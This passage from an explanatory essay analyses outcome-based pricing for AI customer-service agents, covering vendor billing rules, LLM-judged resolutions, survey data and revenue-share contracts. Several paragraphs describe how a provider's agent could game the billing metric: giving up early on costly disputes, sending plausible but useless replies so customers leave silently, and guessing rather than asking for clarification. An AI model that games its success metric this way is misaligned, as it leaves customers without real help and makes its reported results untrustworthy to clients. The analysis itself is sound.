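| $3 per resolution | $2.80 | $0 | $8.00 |
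| 15% of the value | $0.10 | $0 | $32.30 |
| $0.20 per reset, $3 per dispute | $0 | $0 | $33.20 |

At a fee of $2, the provider resolves the resets and passes the disputes to the client's staff, although disputes offer far more surplus. It can do this without openly refusing disputes, by building the agent to handle resets well and give up early on anything else. Raising the fee to $3 gets the disputes resolved, but the client then pays $3 for each reset, which is worth $2.

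The share works well here because the more valuable cases also cost more to resolve. If a reset cost $1 to resolve, the provider would need half of the reset's value to break even, so it wouldn't resolve resets for a 15% share.

Charging different prices for different kinds of case comes closer to a revenue share. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a fee of $0.99 when Fin turns away a sales prospect and $9.99 when it finds that the prospect meets the client's criteria. But the provider earns ten times as much by calling a doubtful prospect qualified, and the client pays the $9.99 whether or not the prospect buys anything. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out the same weakness in HubSpot's fee of $1 for each sales lead its agent recommends.

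Clients can also choose whichever pricing is cheaper for each type of case. Salesforce charges $2 per resolution, however many actions it takes, or $0.10 per action under usage pricing. A client whose password resets take three actions each would pay $0.30 per reset under usage pricing. Mitchell suggests mixing the two in this way, with usage prices for simple conversations and outcome prices for complex ones. If many clients did this, the flat fee would cover mainly cases that are expensive for the provider, which would have to raise the fee.

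Prepayment also weakens the link between pay and results. Mansfield, who advises companies that buy software, reports that Salesforce sells resolutions in prepaid packs, with a minimum of 1,000. At Zendesk, unused resolutions don't roll over. If a client has paid for 1,000 resolutions and will use only 800, resolving one more case earns the provider nothing and uses computing power. Its only reason to resolve the case is that it hopes to sell a larger allowance next time.

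### Who decides that a case is resolved

Prasad Raje, who runs the product at Salesforce, explained the billing rule to Martin. Salesforce charges the $2 if the customer and the agent exchange at least two turns of messages and the customer's last feedback isn't explicitly negative. If the customer goes on to a human, Salesforce charges only if the last feedback was explicitly positive. Silence counts as success, which means two hours without a message from the customer in a chat, or ten minutes on a call. Salesforce therefore charges even when a customer closes the tab and goes to a competitor, because it can't see why she left.

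Salesforce's launch announcement promises no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's rule, that is true only of customers who say they are unhappy or ask for a human. (Mitchell's comparison of sellers has Salesforce charging only when the customer confirms the resolution, which conflicts with Raje's account.)

Zendesk waits longer and adds a check. Under rules it introduced on May 18, 2026, it uses a language model to judge from the conversation, after 72 hours without a follow-up, whether the agent met the request. Zendesk charges for the conversation as a "verified resolution" if the agent did, and otherwise counts it as a "contained resolution", which is free. The change that began in April 2026 concerned which features each plan includes, although The Pricing Conundrum dates Zendesk's current pricing to that month.

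Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar judge, also a language model in the seller's own system. Such a judge can catch an irrelevant answer, but it can't tell a satisfied customer from one who has given up without saying so, since both leave the same transcript. Mitchell notes that many contact centres call a case resolved only if the customer doesn't come back within 30 days.

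This gap affects how the provider handles a refund dispute. Suppose it can send a plausible but useless reply for $0.20, after which 30% of customers give up silently and the rest ask for a human. At $2 per resolution, the useless reply earns $0.40 on average. Passing the case to a human immediately earns nothing, and resolving it loses $1. Even at $3 per resolution, the useless reply earns $0.70, while resolving the dispute earns nothing.

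The fee has to reach $4 before real work pays as well as useless replies. If a better check let only 10% of useless replies through, $3.11 would be enough. The calculation is the same as for a bonus on a test score, where a less reliable marker made the contract more expensive. Even an honest provider could end up with useless replies if it adjusts its agent by trial and error to raise the number of billable cases.

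A customer commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* checked 100 tickets and found that about 30% had been counted as resolved when they were not. This is one company's experience under older rules, so it is weak evidence of the current error rate. If 30% of billed resolutions were false, a price of $1.50 per billed resolution would amount to $2.14 per true one.

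Small details of the definition also matter. Intercom bills for a conversation in which Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves, but not for one in which Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. So when a customer's request is unclear and the customer is likely to leave either way, Intercom earns more on average if Fin guesses than if it asks.

Sellers can also change what they count. Intercom used to charge for Fin only by the resolution. It now charges for "outcomes", which, according to *Understanding Fin outcomes*, include some cases that Fin prepares and then hands to a human, as the client has configured it to do. This work may be useful, but the client still has to pay a person to finish it.

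Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, but its reported success rate now also includes contained resolutions, according to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If 40 of 100 conversations end in verified resolutions and another 20 in contained ones, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60% even though the agent is no better. A client who used the new rate to estimate her savings would be counting cases that Zendesk's own check had failed to confirm.

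If a client disputes a charge, Raje says, Salesforce can give the client session counts and full transcripts to show it applied the rules correctly. In May 2026 Zendesk began to list the tickets behind each client's total. Such records help clients find billing errors, but they can't show whether a customer who went silent got what she needed. Mansfield therefore tells buyers to define a resolution in the order form, with terms for verification, disputes and compensation if the reported rate doesn't match their experience.

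Under a revenue share, the client usually keeps the records that determine the provider's pay, but here the provider keeps them. The client has some evidence that the provider lacks, such as later phone calls and cancelled orders. She could contact a random sample of the customers whose cases she paid for, but the findings would reduce her bill only if the contract allowed it.

### How common outcome pricing is

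According to the analyst firm HFS Research, cited by Mitchell, 76% of customer-service buyers at large companies are open to outcome-based pricing, but only 5% had contracts on that basis as of July 2026. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports a much higher share. In its survey of 830 software decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 18.7% of enterprises used pricing tied to agreed metrics.

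This difference is too large to be sampling error, since a random sample of 830 would usually be within three percentage points of the truth. The two surveys asked different people. HFS's figure covers buyers of customer-service technology, while Futurum asked about enterprise software in general. They may also have counted different things, such as signed contracts in one and any use in the other.

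Futurum's article doesn't give the wording of its survey question. It puts pricing per user at only 17.1%, which is surprisingly low for such a common way to sell software. Perhaps respondents could name only their main pricing model. If so, the share with at least one outcome-based contract would be higher than Futurum's figure, and even further from HFS's 5%.

Neither figure measures revenue shares, because a company that pays $2 per resolution counts as using outcome-based pricing. Both figures are also percentages of companies, not of spending, so a company that tries one small agent counts as much as one that pays for all its software this way.

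### What the client can trace to the provider

A revenue share depends on how much a resolution earned, which a fee per resolution lets both sides ignore. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, distinguish two reasons why a client may not know this amount. She may measure the result badly, or she may measure it well without knowing how much of it the provider caused. An agent that works inside her systems keeps continuous records, which help her measure the result but don't show whether sales rose because of the agent, the market or another project.

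Random errors in the measure did no harm in the earlier case because the provider cared only about its average pay. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos instead assume a consultant who dislikes risk, so the client has to pay him more to accept a noisy measure. Their contract combines a fixed sum with payments for results and for reported inputs, such as hours. It weights results and inputs in inverse proportion to the variance of their noise.

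Suppose poor measurement adds 12 to the noise in results, outside causes add 4, and the noise in reported hours is 4. Results then have a total noise of 16, so they get a quarter of the weight that hours get. Perfect measurement would cut the noise in results to 4 and make the weights equal, but better records could not reduce it further because the remaining 4 comes from outside causes.

AI also makes hours a worse guide to a consultant's effort, because he can now produce in an afternoon what used to take a team several weeks. If the noise in hours rose to 16, the contract would put four times as much weight on results as on hours. But the total incentive would be weaker, since the consultant would face more risk for the same effort. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect many clients to settle on a mix of fixed and variable pay rather than move to pure outcome pricing.

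McKinsey reportedly disclosed in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees come from outcome-based pricing. Some human experts do work for a true share, in jobs where the result is already a sum of money. Recovery auditors, who look for money that a client has overpaid, charge for each dollar they recover, and merger advisers charge according to the value of the deal.

The published terms for AI services fall short of a revenue share. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos write that Salesforce captures a share of the value its agents create where it can attribute that value, but they cite no contract, and the $2 fee doesn't vary with what a resolution is worth. Sierra bills for some outcomes that are close to revenue, such as extra sales and cancellations its agent prevents, but it publishes neither prices nor percentages. None of the outcome prices quoted above for Salesforce, Zendesk,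 Intercom and HubSpot is a percentage of the client's revenue or savings. Privately negotiated contracts may differ.

Such a contract would require an estimate of how much revenue the agent caused. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cancellation requests and 300 of those customers stay, each worth $60 to the client. A 20% share of that revenue is $3,600, but some of the customers would have stayed anyway. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos recommend randomised comparisons to measure this, so the client could keep the agent away from a random group of customers. If 20% of that group stayed, then about 200 of the 300 would have stayed without the agent. The agent caused only the other 100 to stay, and a 20% share of the revenue from them is $1,200.

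The other $2,400 doesn't make the provider work harder, because the provider earns $12 for each additional customer it persuades under either contract. Paying it may even do harm if the provider can choose whom to approach, because the customers who were going to stay anyway are the easiest to persuade.
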